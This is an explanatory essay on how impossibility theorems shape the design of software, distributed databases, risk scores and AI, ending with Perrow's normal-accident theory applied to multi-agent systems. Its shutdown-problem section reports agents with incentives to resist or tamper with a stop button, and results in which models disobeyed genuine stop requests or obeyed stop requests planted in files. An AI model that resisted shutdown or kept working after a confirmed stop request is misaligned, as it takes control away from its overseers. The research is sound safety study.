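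This is strong evidence that verification can be intractable in the worst case yet feasible for real software. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so no search could try them all, but the proofs cover every one because they follow the structure of the code. Programmers wrote these libraries without planning to prove them correct, so the result doesn't depend on severe design restrictions from the start. However, it doesn't show how often such proofs would succeed across all software. Claude had to patch some programs first, and Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that it could not prove.

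The guarantees are also narrow. They apply to 239 entry points, in single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. A library could still have bugs elsewhere, or return a wrong answer without crashing. Other teams are extending the methods to more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on the x86 processors found in most servers.

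Even when proofs are easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove, which Brooks thought was the hardest problem. Tolmach and Klaus observe in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to choosing the right model and specification.

None of these proofs covers the behaviour of a large neural network. The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and someone could probably prove by similar methods that it never crashes. But what the model writes depends on billions of numbers set during training. A proof that the program doesn't crash would hold for any values of those numbers, so it would apply equally to a helpful model and a malicious one.

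To prove more, people would need a precise definition of a harmful output, and nobody has one that covers open-ended conversation or action. They would also need a structure for the proof to follow. Programmers divide a library into functions, each with a purpose they can state, so a proof can deal with them one at a time, but training does not divide a network this way. Researchers have proved narrow properties of much smaller networks. For the largest ones, engineers have so far escaped the theorems only in the ordinary software around the model, such as a filter, a sandbox or a kernel.

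### The cost of restriction

The remaining objection is that people may not want a system simple enough to check. Gumbau Mezquita goes through several ways of confining an AI and finds that each removes some ability. If designers let an agent plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, they can check its decisions, but it cannot take account of anything that happens later. If they cut it off from networks and machinery, it can only answer questions. How much ability is lost is an empirical question, and the seL4 example shows that some restrictions remove little, since programs on that kernel can still compute anything. But an agent allowed to do very little in the world is of limited use as an agent.

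Developers may also reject a safer design even when it requires only a modest sacrifice. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three barriers to the use of verified software: suitable tools may not exist, using them may be expensive, and people may not adopt the verified code even when it is available. AI is likely to help with many of these problems, but organisations change slowly even when they have access to a better product. Competition further discourages AI companies from restricting their agents. A company that does so bears the whole loss of usefulness, while much of the benefit goes to other people, and a rival without the restrictions can offer a more capable product.

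Programmers accept the eBPF verifier's refusals partly because they have no choice. Linux's maintainers imposed the check on everyone who loads an eBPF program, so nobody gains an advantage by skipping it. AI developers have no common gatekeeper, so each decides how much generality to give up.

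## The view that the theorems set trade-offs among which designers must choose

Giving up generality so that people can check a system is one of many possible trade-offs. Impossibility results often prove only that several good properties cannot all hold at once, without ruling out smaller combinations of them. Some designers therefore use these results to work out which property matters least in the case at hand and how little of it they could give up.

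The best evidence that designers can work within such trade-offs comes from distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate over a network. In the 1980s, researchers proved theorems limiting what these networks can do, yet banks and airlines now depend on such networks every day.

### How computers reach agreement

When a bank moves money between two databases, either both or neither must record the transfer. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no method can guarantee this kind of agreement if even one machine might stop without warning.

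In the model, each machine starts with a 0 or a 1. The machines must never settle on different values, and at least one must eventually decide. Both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out always choosing 0. The network delivers every message exactly once, but a message can take any length of time and the machines have no shared clock. A machine therefore can't tell whether another has stopped or is slow.

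The proof constructs a run in which nobody ever decides. Call a state of the network open if both outcomes are still possible.

1. Some starting state is open. Suppose none were. Arrange the starting states in a chain, so that neighbours differ in one machine's value. Somewhere in the chain, a state that always leads to 0 is next to one that always leads to 1. If the machine on which they differ stops at once, the others can't tell the two states apart and must decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.
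2. From any open state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still be in an open state. Otherwise there would be two states, one step apart, such that delivering the message fixes the outcome at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second. If the step and the message involve different machines, their order makes no difference, so the outcomes can't differ. If they involve the same machine, suppose it pauses. The others have to decide without it, although its next steps could still push the result either way.
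3. The network can therefore deliver the oldest messages in turn and pass from one open state to the next forever.

No machine fails in this run. The machines never decide because their method has to allow for a failure.

Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of reliable databases. They wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice". They suggested more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. Their paper also gives a method that works whenever more than half of the machines are running at the start and none stops later.

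In 1983 Michael Ben-Or published a method that uses chance to bring machines to agreement. Machines that see no clear majority flip coins, and once enough of the coins match, the machines agree. They could keep flipping forever, but the probability of that is zero. With five machines, all the coins match in one round out of 16 on average. With 50 it would take hundreds of trillions of rounds, so later methods give the machines a common coin.

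Most working systems rely on timing instead. In Paxos, a widely used method devised by Leslie Lamport, the machines follow a leader and replace it if it sends no messages for too long. When the network is slow, they may keep replacing leaders and decide nothing, but they never make two conflicting decisions. As the theorem requires, some patterns of delays could stall Paxos forever, but real delays seldom follow such a pattern for long.

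### Consistency against availability

A second theorem concerns data that a company keeps in several places. A network partition is a break that stops some machines from exchanging messages with others. By the CAP theorem, no shared database can have all of these properties:

- **Consistency:** every user sees what amounts to a single up-to-date copy of the data.
- **Availability:** every request gets an answer.
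- **Partition tolerance:** the system keeps working through a network partition.

Suppose an airline has data centres in London and Sydney, and the link between them fails when a flight has one seat left. A customer in each city asks for it. If both centres answer without checking with each other, they may sell the seat twice, but if one waits for the other, its customer gets no answer.

According to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), engineers had known of this trade-off since the 1970s and rediscovered it when web companies began to spread their data around the world. It became popular as the rule that designers may pick two of three properties. Eric Brewer, who had proposed the principle with Armando Fox, wrote in *CAP Twelve Years Later* (2012) that this version "was always misleading". Designers who plan for partitions can have some of all three. For instance, if ten seats remained,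 the airline could let each centre sell five until the link worked again.

Google's Spanner, a database that spans data centres across the world, shows how small the sacrifice can be. Spanner gives up availability during a partition: the side with a majority of the machines usually carries on, while users on the other side have to wait. Yet in 2017 Brewer, by then a vice-president at Google, put its availability inside the company at better than 99.999 per cent, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Many of its users don't write code to handle outages. Chubby, a related Google service, reached 99.99958 per cent. By 2009 it had become so dependable that engineers began shutting it down on purpose to keep track of what relied on it.

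Network problems accounted for only 7.6 per cent of the incidents on Spanner. Users' own errors, such as overloading it, accounted for 52.5 per cent. Software bugs caused 13.3 per cent, including the two biggest outages. Brewer attributes the low share of network problems mainly to the fact that Google owns the whole network, usually connects each data centre to it by at least three independent fibres, and has spent years learning to limit the damage from faulty updates. Many people credit Spanner's precisely synchronised clocks, but they contribute little.

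Google's engineers made partitions in Spanner so rare that other faults mattered more. This did not refute the theorem, which concerns availability of 100 per cent. The strategy suits accidental dangers in conditions that the designer controls, but an enemy who wanted Spanner to fail could try to cut all the fibres at once.

### Fair risk scores

Some trade-offs affect every decision a system makes. American courts use computer-generated scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 Julia Angwin and other journalists argued that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant the same chance of another arrest in either group. Both sides could be right, because groups can differ in their base rates, the share of people who are in fact arrested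 again.

Alexandra Chouldechova derived the conflict from a simple identity. Suppose a tool flags some people as high-risk. Its precision is the share of flagged people who are later arrested, and its miss rate is the share of later-arrested people whom it fails to flag. Let both be the same for two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
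| Later arrested (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but not arrested | 100 | 40 |
| All people not arrested | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

A person in Group 1 who will not be arrested again is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in Group 2. Nothing about the tool's inner workings entered the calculation. In general, with p for the base rate:

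> false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

If a tool has the same precision and miss rate across groups but the proportion of actual cases (p) differs, its false-positive rates must also differ, unless it produces no false positives or no true positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their first condition is calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, three-tenths are later arrested. The other two are that people who will be arrested get the same average score in both groups, and that people who won't be arrested do too. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

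> p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

If two groups have different base rates, both equations can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the scores predict every case perfectly. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The same limit applies to a judge's estimates, so abolishing the software would not remove the conflict.

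Accepting small violations doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the conditions hold even approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. Better prediction narrows the gap between the groups' false-positive rates. If the precision in the example rose to 0.99 and the miss rate fell to 0.01, those rates would be 1 per cent and 0.25 per cent. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged. Nobody can predict arrests nearly that well, so for now courts have to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation.

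### Advice that an attacker can read

A chatbot that gives advice without knowing who is asking faces a similar choice. When a user asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a colleague unhappy, it refused. When the user claimed to fear such treatment and asked what to look out for, it gave a list that a bully could also use. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* whether a cleverer answer could help the target without helping the bully.

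They model the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules, but working out the best way to play may be too hard for them. The best way is usually a mixture, like a guard who picks at random, in the right proportions, which door to watch. The AI can calculate anything and gives advice. Three conditions cannot all hold:

1. **Full helpfulness:** in every game, the advice enables the defender to work out her best strategy.
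2. **Some restraint:** in at least one game, the advice does not enable the attacker to work out his.
3. **Public advice:** both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

To see why, suppose the first and third conditions hold. The attacker reads the same advice as the defender and, by assumption, can calculate whatever she can, so he can work out her best strategy. He then finds the attacks that do best against it. Except in rare borderline games, there are as many of these attacks as there are moves in her mixture. His own best strategy combines them in the proportions that make all the moves in her mixture equally good for her. He can find these proportions by solving a set of linear equations with exactly one solution. The second condition therefore fails in every game.

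The theorem describes a real trade-off only if the attacker could not have found his best strategy without the AI, which depends on an unproved separation between complexity classes. The harm is also limited for a defender who plays her best strategy. She is guaranteed a certain average result however well the attacker plays, so if the advice is published, she loses only what she might have gained from his mistakes. Publication mainly endangers defenders who never consult the AI.

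Mattsson and colleagues also give an example in which secrecy is essential. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the attacker and defender each search one. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure, worth 1. Otherwise each gets 1/2. With no advice, the defender gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only her where to look, she gets the whole treasure when the attacker guesses wrong and half when he guesses right, an average of 3/4. If the AI tells both, they go to the same place and she gets 1/2, the same as her average with no advice.

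But some information helps only one side. Another of their games has four equally likely situations. Only the defender's choice matters in two of them, and only the attacker's matters in the other two. If an AI publicly reveals which situation holds when it is one of the first two, but doesn't distinguish between the other two, the defender's average rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Telling everyone everything leaves it at 1/2. So public advice can be useful, although working out the best information to reveal can be computationally very hard.

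An AI can also do harm by staying silent. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which it is will launch a minor attack. If a well-meaning AI can prove to everyone that the defender is strong, it will do so, because the proof deters any attack. An attacker who hears nothing can then infer that the defender is weak and launch a major attack. In the paper's example, adding the AI lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. An AI that could commit in advance to saying nothing would avoid this loss.

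Any two of the three conditions are compatible, so designers can choose which to drop:

| Dropped condition | What becomes possible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public advice | Full help for the defender alone, through vetted accounts, follow-up questions or encrypted answers | Attackers can pose as defenders |
| Full helpfulness | Vague advice, or none, for everyone | Honest users lose, and competition discourages it |
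| Some restraint | Full advice for everyone | Attackers gain as well |

AI companies already drop the first by giving selected organisations early access to their most capable models. This works to the extent that the companies can tell users apart. Mattsson and colleagues point out that an attacker may behave well for several rounds if what they can obtain later is valuable enough to justify the effort.

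### Agents that accept being switched off

Designers have at least one tolerable choice in the examples so far, but it isn't clear that they have one in the shutdown problem, which makes it a harder test. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) defines the task as designing a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Here, an agent prefers one outcome to another if it acts as though it does, whatever goes on inside it.

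Suppose people will press the button with probability g if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can also interfere, which lowers the probability to f or raises it to h. Let P be what the agent expects if someone presses the button, and U what it expects if nobody does. Interfering to prevent the pressing gives

> f × P + (1 − f) × U

and leaving the button alone gives the same mixture with g in place of f. Since f is smaller than g, prevention gives a better chance of U. Thornley's First Theorem is that an agent that prefers U will prevent the pressing, and one that prefers P will try to cause it. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of what it prefers, and doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

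This argument would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The Second Theorem implies that such agents are hard to build if their preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Exact indifference is hard to maintain because the slightest improvement to one outcome makes the agent prefer it. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers to discover more facts rather than fewer. It might discover between 0 and 5 facts before an early shutdown, or between 0 and 5 before a late one, which gives 36 pairs of early and late outcomes. Each early outcome can tie with at most one late outcome, so the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 pairs. In at least 30, it has a preference about when it shuts down, and so often a reason to interfere.

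The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to interfere with its shutdown. If the fact-finder is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 now, it will give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from finding the 101. More patient agents will give up more, but agents with little patience aren't very useful.

For each condition, Thornley asks whether people could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would keep the agent safe to switch off. Thornley finds "zero conditions for which both answers are a clear 'yes'". Trainers who try to make an agent dislike tampering might teach it an aversion only to the methods they thought of, because there are endless ways to tamper, including threats, misleading arguments and decoy buttons.

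Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the First Theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog that prefers eating something foul to leaving it may still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that wants to keep running may stop when asked, because it gives weight to what people want or because an urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. The objection seems right against anyone who infers from the theorem alone that AI will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It is less reassuring as a basis for design, because the agent must have learned the right kind of respect for requests, and Thornley doubts that training can ensure this.

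Thornley proposes dropping completeness. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone who can't choose between careers in music and law usually remains undecided if the law firm offers another hundred dollars. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have settled the choice. An agent with incomplete preferences could lack a preference in all 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer for any given time of shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, with shutdown as one of its cases.

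Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a way to train such agents and tried it on simple ones that collect coins in a small grid. A button in the grid delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices, and on the i-th run a coin of value c earns

> λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c / m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Choosing the same length again and again shrinks the reward. Since the agent can't remember what it chose last time, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect all the coins it can.

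In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models and tested them on cases they had not seen. They measured neutrality, which is 1 when an agent picks between two lengths at even odds, and usefulness, the share of the available coins it collects given the length it picks. Two kinds of game-playing network scored about 0.75 on both measures. A language model that chose among written options scored 0.96 on neutrality and 1 on usefulness. In a further experiment, language models could pay to influence when they would shut down. The training cut the average probability that they did so from 62 to 30 per cent for a Qwen model and from 42 to 23 per cent for a Llama model. These are large reductions, but the settings were very simple and a good deal of interference remained.

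Thorstad also objects that this safety sacrifices too much performance. A neutral agent takes the short run half the time, even if a longer run would let it collect a thousand coins instead of one. It still gets the maximum usefulness score because the measure compares it only with other agents whose runs are just as long. Cullen and colleagues accept that the total number of coins would better match the ordinary meaning of "useful", but an agent that maximised that total would always choose to delay its shutdown, which is the behaviour they want to avoid. They also cite a proof by Thornley that, under uncertainty and some further assumptions, these agents would act as if they could not affect the chance of shutdown. Such an agent could still plan a long project. It would lose performance mainly on work that requires it to keep itself running, and nobody has measured how much useful work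 that includes.

Existing AI agents face a simpler dilemma, because a request to stop may come from their operator or from an attacker. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, interrupted seven models with such requests partway through recorded tasks. In some runs the models had no way to check who had sent a request, and in others they could verify the operator's digital signature. The researchers also planted false requests in files that the models read. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks at the command line:

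| Model | Disobeyed a genuine request, no check available | Obeyed a planted request, no check available | Disobeyed a genuine request, check available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 | 8.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 | 0.4% |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 | 3.9% |
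| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 | 11.7% |

When the models could not check whether a request to stop was genuine, those most willing to stop for their operator also tended to be the easiest to fool, though DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both counts. When they could check, six of the seven disobeyed genuine requests less often. This supports looking for the condition that creates a trade-off, which here was that genuine and false requests looked alike. But some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, in one case because a fix was finished but not yet submitted.

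### Reformulating the problem

Designers can also respond to an impossibility result by questioning whether they asked for the right thing. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit research organisation, includes this approach in its programme, though in 2026 it was still choosing the topics of its working groups. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. They want to specify safety properties before anyone builds a system, and to find mechanisms that provably deliver them. They say an impossibility result "may show that a problem must be reformulated".

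RESI's founders take cryptography as their model. Early ciphers were repeatedly broken and repaired. Progress came when researchers found precise definitions of security that a system could meet under stated assumptions, and then invented systems that met them. The founders expect definitions and mechanisms for AI to develop together in the same way, with each new mechanism suggesting better definitions.

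Kalai's work on hallucination suggests how a new definition of the goal could help. The proof that some false statements are unavoidable is no longer an obstacle if the goal is a model that abstains when unsure. But a new definition is only useful if it covers what people were worried about. Users can accept "I don't know" as an answer about a stranger's birthday. RESI's founders have not yet shown that a similar definition exists for the safety of a machine much more capable than people, and they describe the institute as a bet that one can be found.

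### When every option is bad

Designers may have to choose among options that are all unacceptable. Suppose the same advice would help one laboratory develop a vaccine and another turn a virus into a weapon. Giving it to everyone could lead to a great many deaths, and so could withholding it from everyone. Giving it only to approved laboratories is better, but a single impostor might be enough to cause a disaster. Mattsson and colleagues' theorem implies that designers can't escape this choice by finding a cleverer answer to publish.

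How bad the choices are depends largely on how much a designer gains from a small concession, and this differs a great deal between theorems. Under CAP, accepting 99.999 per cent availability instead of perfect availability was enough to make the conflict unimportant to most users. With risk scores, allowing small violations of fairness gains almost nothing when base rates differ and predictions are poor. In the shutdown problem, Thornley found that each increase in an agent's patience makes it more useful but also willing to give up more to interfere with the button. All three theorems rule out having every desired property at once, but a designer who knows only that can't tell whether to expect a minor nuisance or a dilemma.

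It also matters who makes the choice, because the people who choose may not be the ones harmed. An airline that sells a seat twice has to deal with the angry passenger, but when a wrong risk score keeps someone in jail, the harm falls on that person rather than on the company that sold the score. Thornley notes that if researchers learn to build agents that are safe to switch off but not useful, developers may choose to build useful ones that are not safe to switch off.

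Designers can always choose not to build the system. For risk scores this achieves little, because judges would still make predictions, and the same theorem applies to those. For a new kind of AI it would avoid the trade-off altogether, but only if competitors also refrained, and it would mean losing whatever good the system might have done.

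## The view that accidents follow from how a system is organised, without any theorem

Some writers advise against building certain systems at all, without relying on a theorem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that nuclear plants and some other technologies will sooner or later have accidents that no amount of care can prevent, because of the way their parts are connected. His evidence is case histories, so his claim is the empirical one of the four kinds of "cannot".

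### Complexity and coupling

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, starts from the premise that nothing people build or run is perfect. Designers add backups and alarms, which take care of most single failures. But occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Two features of a system make this dangerous:

- **Interactive complexity:** parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and often can't see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one place can cause trouble somewhere apparently unrelated.
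- **Tight coupling:** processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

Perrow sorts technologies by these two features:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |

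Perrow argues that only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are prone to what he calls system accidents, or normal accidents. A dam is tightly coupled, since nobody can stop the flood once it breaks, but everyone understands what happened. A university is complex and full of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled enough to find a substitute for an absent teacher. Systems with both features are also hard to manage. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the centre, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the fault, and Perrow doubts that an organisation can provide both.

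### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example is the accident on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor heated water in a sealed loop, which passed its heat to a second loop that drove the turbines. A *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*, written for a university course, gives the sequence:

1. About a cup of water leaked from a seal and probably caused a false signal, which stopped the pumps in the second loop. The reactor could no longer get rid of its heat.
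2. Emergency pumps started, but the valves in their pipes had stayed closed since maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two warning lights, and the operators took eight minutes to find the problem.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel went on giving off heat. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then stuck open and let the cooling water drain away.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve was closed. In fact, the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

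All four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds. Emergency injection pumps then began to flood the core with cold water, but the operators saw signs that a tank was about to overfill and, as their training required, cut the flow back, which made matters worse. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and over half the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours in had not seen what was wrong.

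Each of the four failures would have been easy to handle alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow infers that safeguards can create new ways to fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives a starker case from the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Safeguards can also encourage risk-taking. Managers approved the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 partly because they believed that a second rubber seal would hold if the first failed, but both failed in the cold weather.

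### In what sense the accidents are inevitable

Perrow uses "normal" to mean built into the system, rather than frequent: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Downer explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) why such accidents might be unavoidable. A particular combination of small faults may have a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, but a large plant has billions of possible combinations. Engineers can't identify the dangerous combinations beforehand, because each fault looks like countless others that do no harm.

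The strength of this argument depends on how many combinations of faults are dangerous and how likely each one is, which nobody knows. A machine with 10,000 parts has about 50 million possible pairs of faults and 167 billion possible triples. If a billion of these combinations each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 63 per cent, but different numbers would give a negligible risk.

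Whether an accident is inevitable also depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding an accident for 500 years is below 1 per cent. If people learn from experience and halve the risk every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent, however long the system runs. Perrow accepts that such learning is common. Almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become simpler or more loosely coupled. For example, jet engines are simpler than piston engines, and fixed lanes and separation rules made air traffic control less tightly coupled.

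Perrow applies the theory to only a few accidents. He excludes the Challenger explosion, the Chernobyl disaster and the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. Few system accidents become catastrophes, because that also requires bad luck with things like the wind and the number of people nearby. Perrow also reports some evidence against wider fears of this kind. When many computers mishandled the date at the start of 2000, the failures stayed isolated, which suggested that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

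Perrow claims that no way of managing a complex, tightly coupled system can keep it free of system accidents. This resembles an impossibility result, but there is no proof, and the class of systems it covers has no exact boundary. The claim is a generalisation from experience, and other researchers soon offered apparent exceptions.

### Organisations with good records

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied organisations that did dangerous work with few disasters, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises their explanation, which is that people in these organisations worry constantly about failure, distrust simple accounts of problems, and defer to whoever has the relevant experience.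 On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, and at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops the aircraft.

These cases are weaker evidence against Perrow than they appear. Roberts counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation still in business would pass this test. They also deny that the systems were complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a carrier could delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and a colleague themselves wrote that the staff had "nearly full knowledge" of the technology. If so, these organisations may be safe for the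 reasons Perrow would give. Because the researchers picked these organisations for their good records, nobody knows how many others with the same habits have had disasters.

Scott Sagan tried to test both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. By Perrow's account, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and people often failed to learn from accidents or drew lessons that made things worse, because the interests of rival groups, the pressure to produce and "macho" values took priority over safety.

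Leveson and colleagues reply that the near misses could show either luck or effective defences, and that in more than sixty years no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident. But if the risk is constant, sixty years without an accidental detonation rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one every twenty years. Sagan's findings about learning are more informative than this record, because high-reliability theory predicts that organisations that take safety seriously will learn from their mistakes.

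### Whether the theory can be tested, and whether design is fixed

Leveson and colleagues also compare Perrow's chart with accident records. Aircraft are in the chart's dangerous corner but have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining is well outside it and has always been dangerous. Perrow could answer that his theory predicts only system accidents, and that miners die in accidents with simpler causes. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because someone must then classify each accident after it happens.

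Perrow conceded a "possible circularity" in a footnote, because he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. According to Leveson and colleagues, the remedy is to measure these features in each design instead of assigning a whole industry to one place on Perrow's chart. Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that did something like this for the petroleum industry and supported his theory.

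Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the perspective does not appear to be falsifiable, for two reasons. A system that has had no accidents could still have one, and whether an accident counts as normal depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, if the system at Three Mile Island is just the pipes, valves and control room, the accident was a chance combination of four small faults. But Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, include the organisation in the system, and describe staff who for years had handled minor anomalies with improvised workarounds. On their reading, better management could have prevented the accident.

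Leveson's other main criticism is that Perrow treats design as fixed. In Brooks's terms, he treats the complexity of a nuclear plant as essential, when much of it is accidental. Engineers choose how tightly to connect the parts, and reactor designs vary between countries. Leveson and colleagues accept that backups add complexity, but consider them among the least effective ways to make a system safe. It is usually better and cheaper to replace a hazardous material, separate parts that don't need to be connected, or add an interlock, such as a switch that cuts the power when someone opens a door.

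This criticism is right about the theory's gloomier statements, but Perrow makes similar recommendations. For example, he suggests moving pools of spent fuel away from reactors, and he mentions Canadian reactors that are reportedly more forgiving than American ones, though far less efficient. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether companies and governments will accept the loss of efficiency.

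Leveson and colleagues are more pessimistic than Perrow in one respect, because they think accidents can happen when nothing has failed. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and produced a brief, normal signal. The software treated this signal as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines. The craft crashed although every part had met its specification. Proving each part correct would not have prevented the crash unless someone had also thought to specify how the legs and the software should work together.

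### Whether deployed AI meets Perrow's conditions

Researchers have applied these ideas to AI. Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) followed Perrow in advising developers to focus on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes.

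Large AI models are hard to understand, which makes the first condition plausible. The second depends on how people use them. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, a newsletter item, observes that language models were already complex, but were not tightly coupled to other systems until OpenAI began to support plug-ins. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it provides slack, which a chain of AI agents acting on each other's output may lack.

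*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how errors could spread along such a chain when one agent makes a mistake and the next accepts it as valid input. Agents that communicate in ordinary language have more ways to express an error. Agents also often lose track of the overall goal, so they fail to notice that something has gone wrong. If ten agents in a row each do their part correctly 99 per cent of the time, and none catches another's errors, about one job in ten goes wrong.

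*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes research arguing that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. The remedies it reports include limiting the damage any fault can do and checking each sensitive action against a fixed rule. These measures loosen the coupling, much as sectors do in air traffic control. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "strong coupling" as a risk, but uses the term for agents that are too close and too similar, rather than for a lack of slack.

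There is little evidence so far that deployed AI has system accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence of failures among interacting agents in deployed systems "limited". The lack of evidence may partly reflect poor reporting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out useful records such as an agent's chain of thought.

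Two incidents in 2026 come closer, but neither is a clear case. In March, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in a week, one lasting six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to changes staff had made with AI's help. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause was an engineer's action rather than faulty AI-written code.

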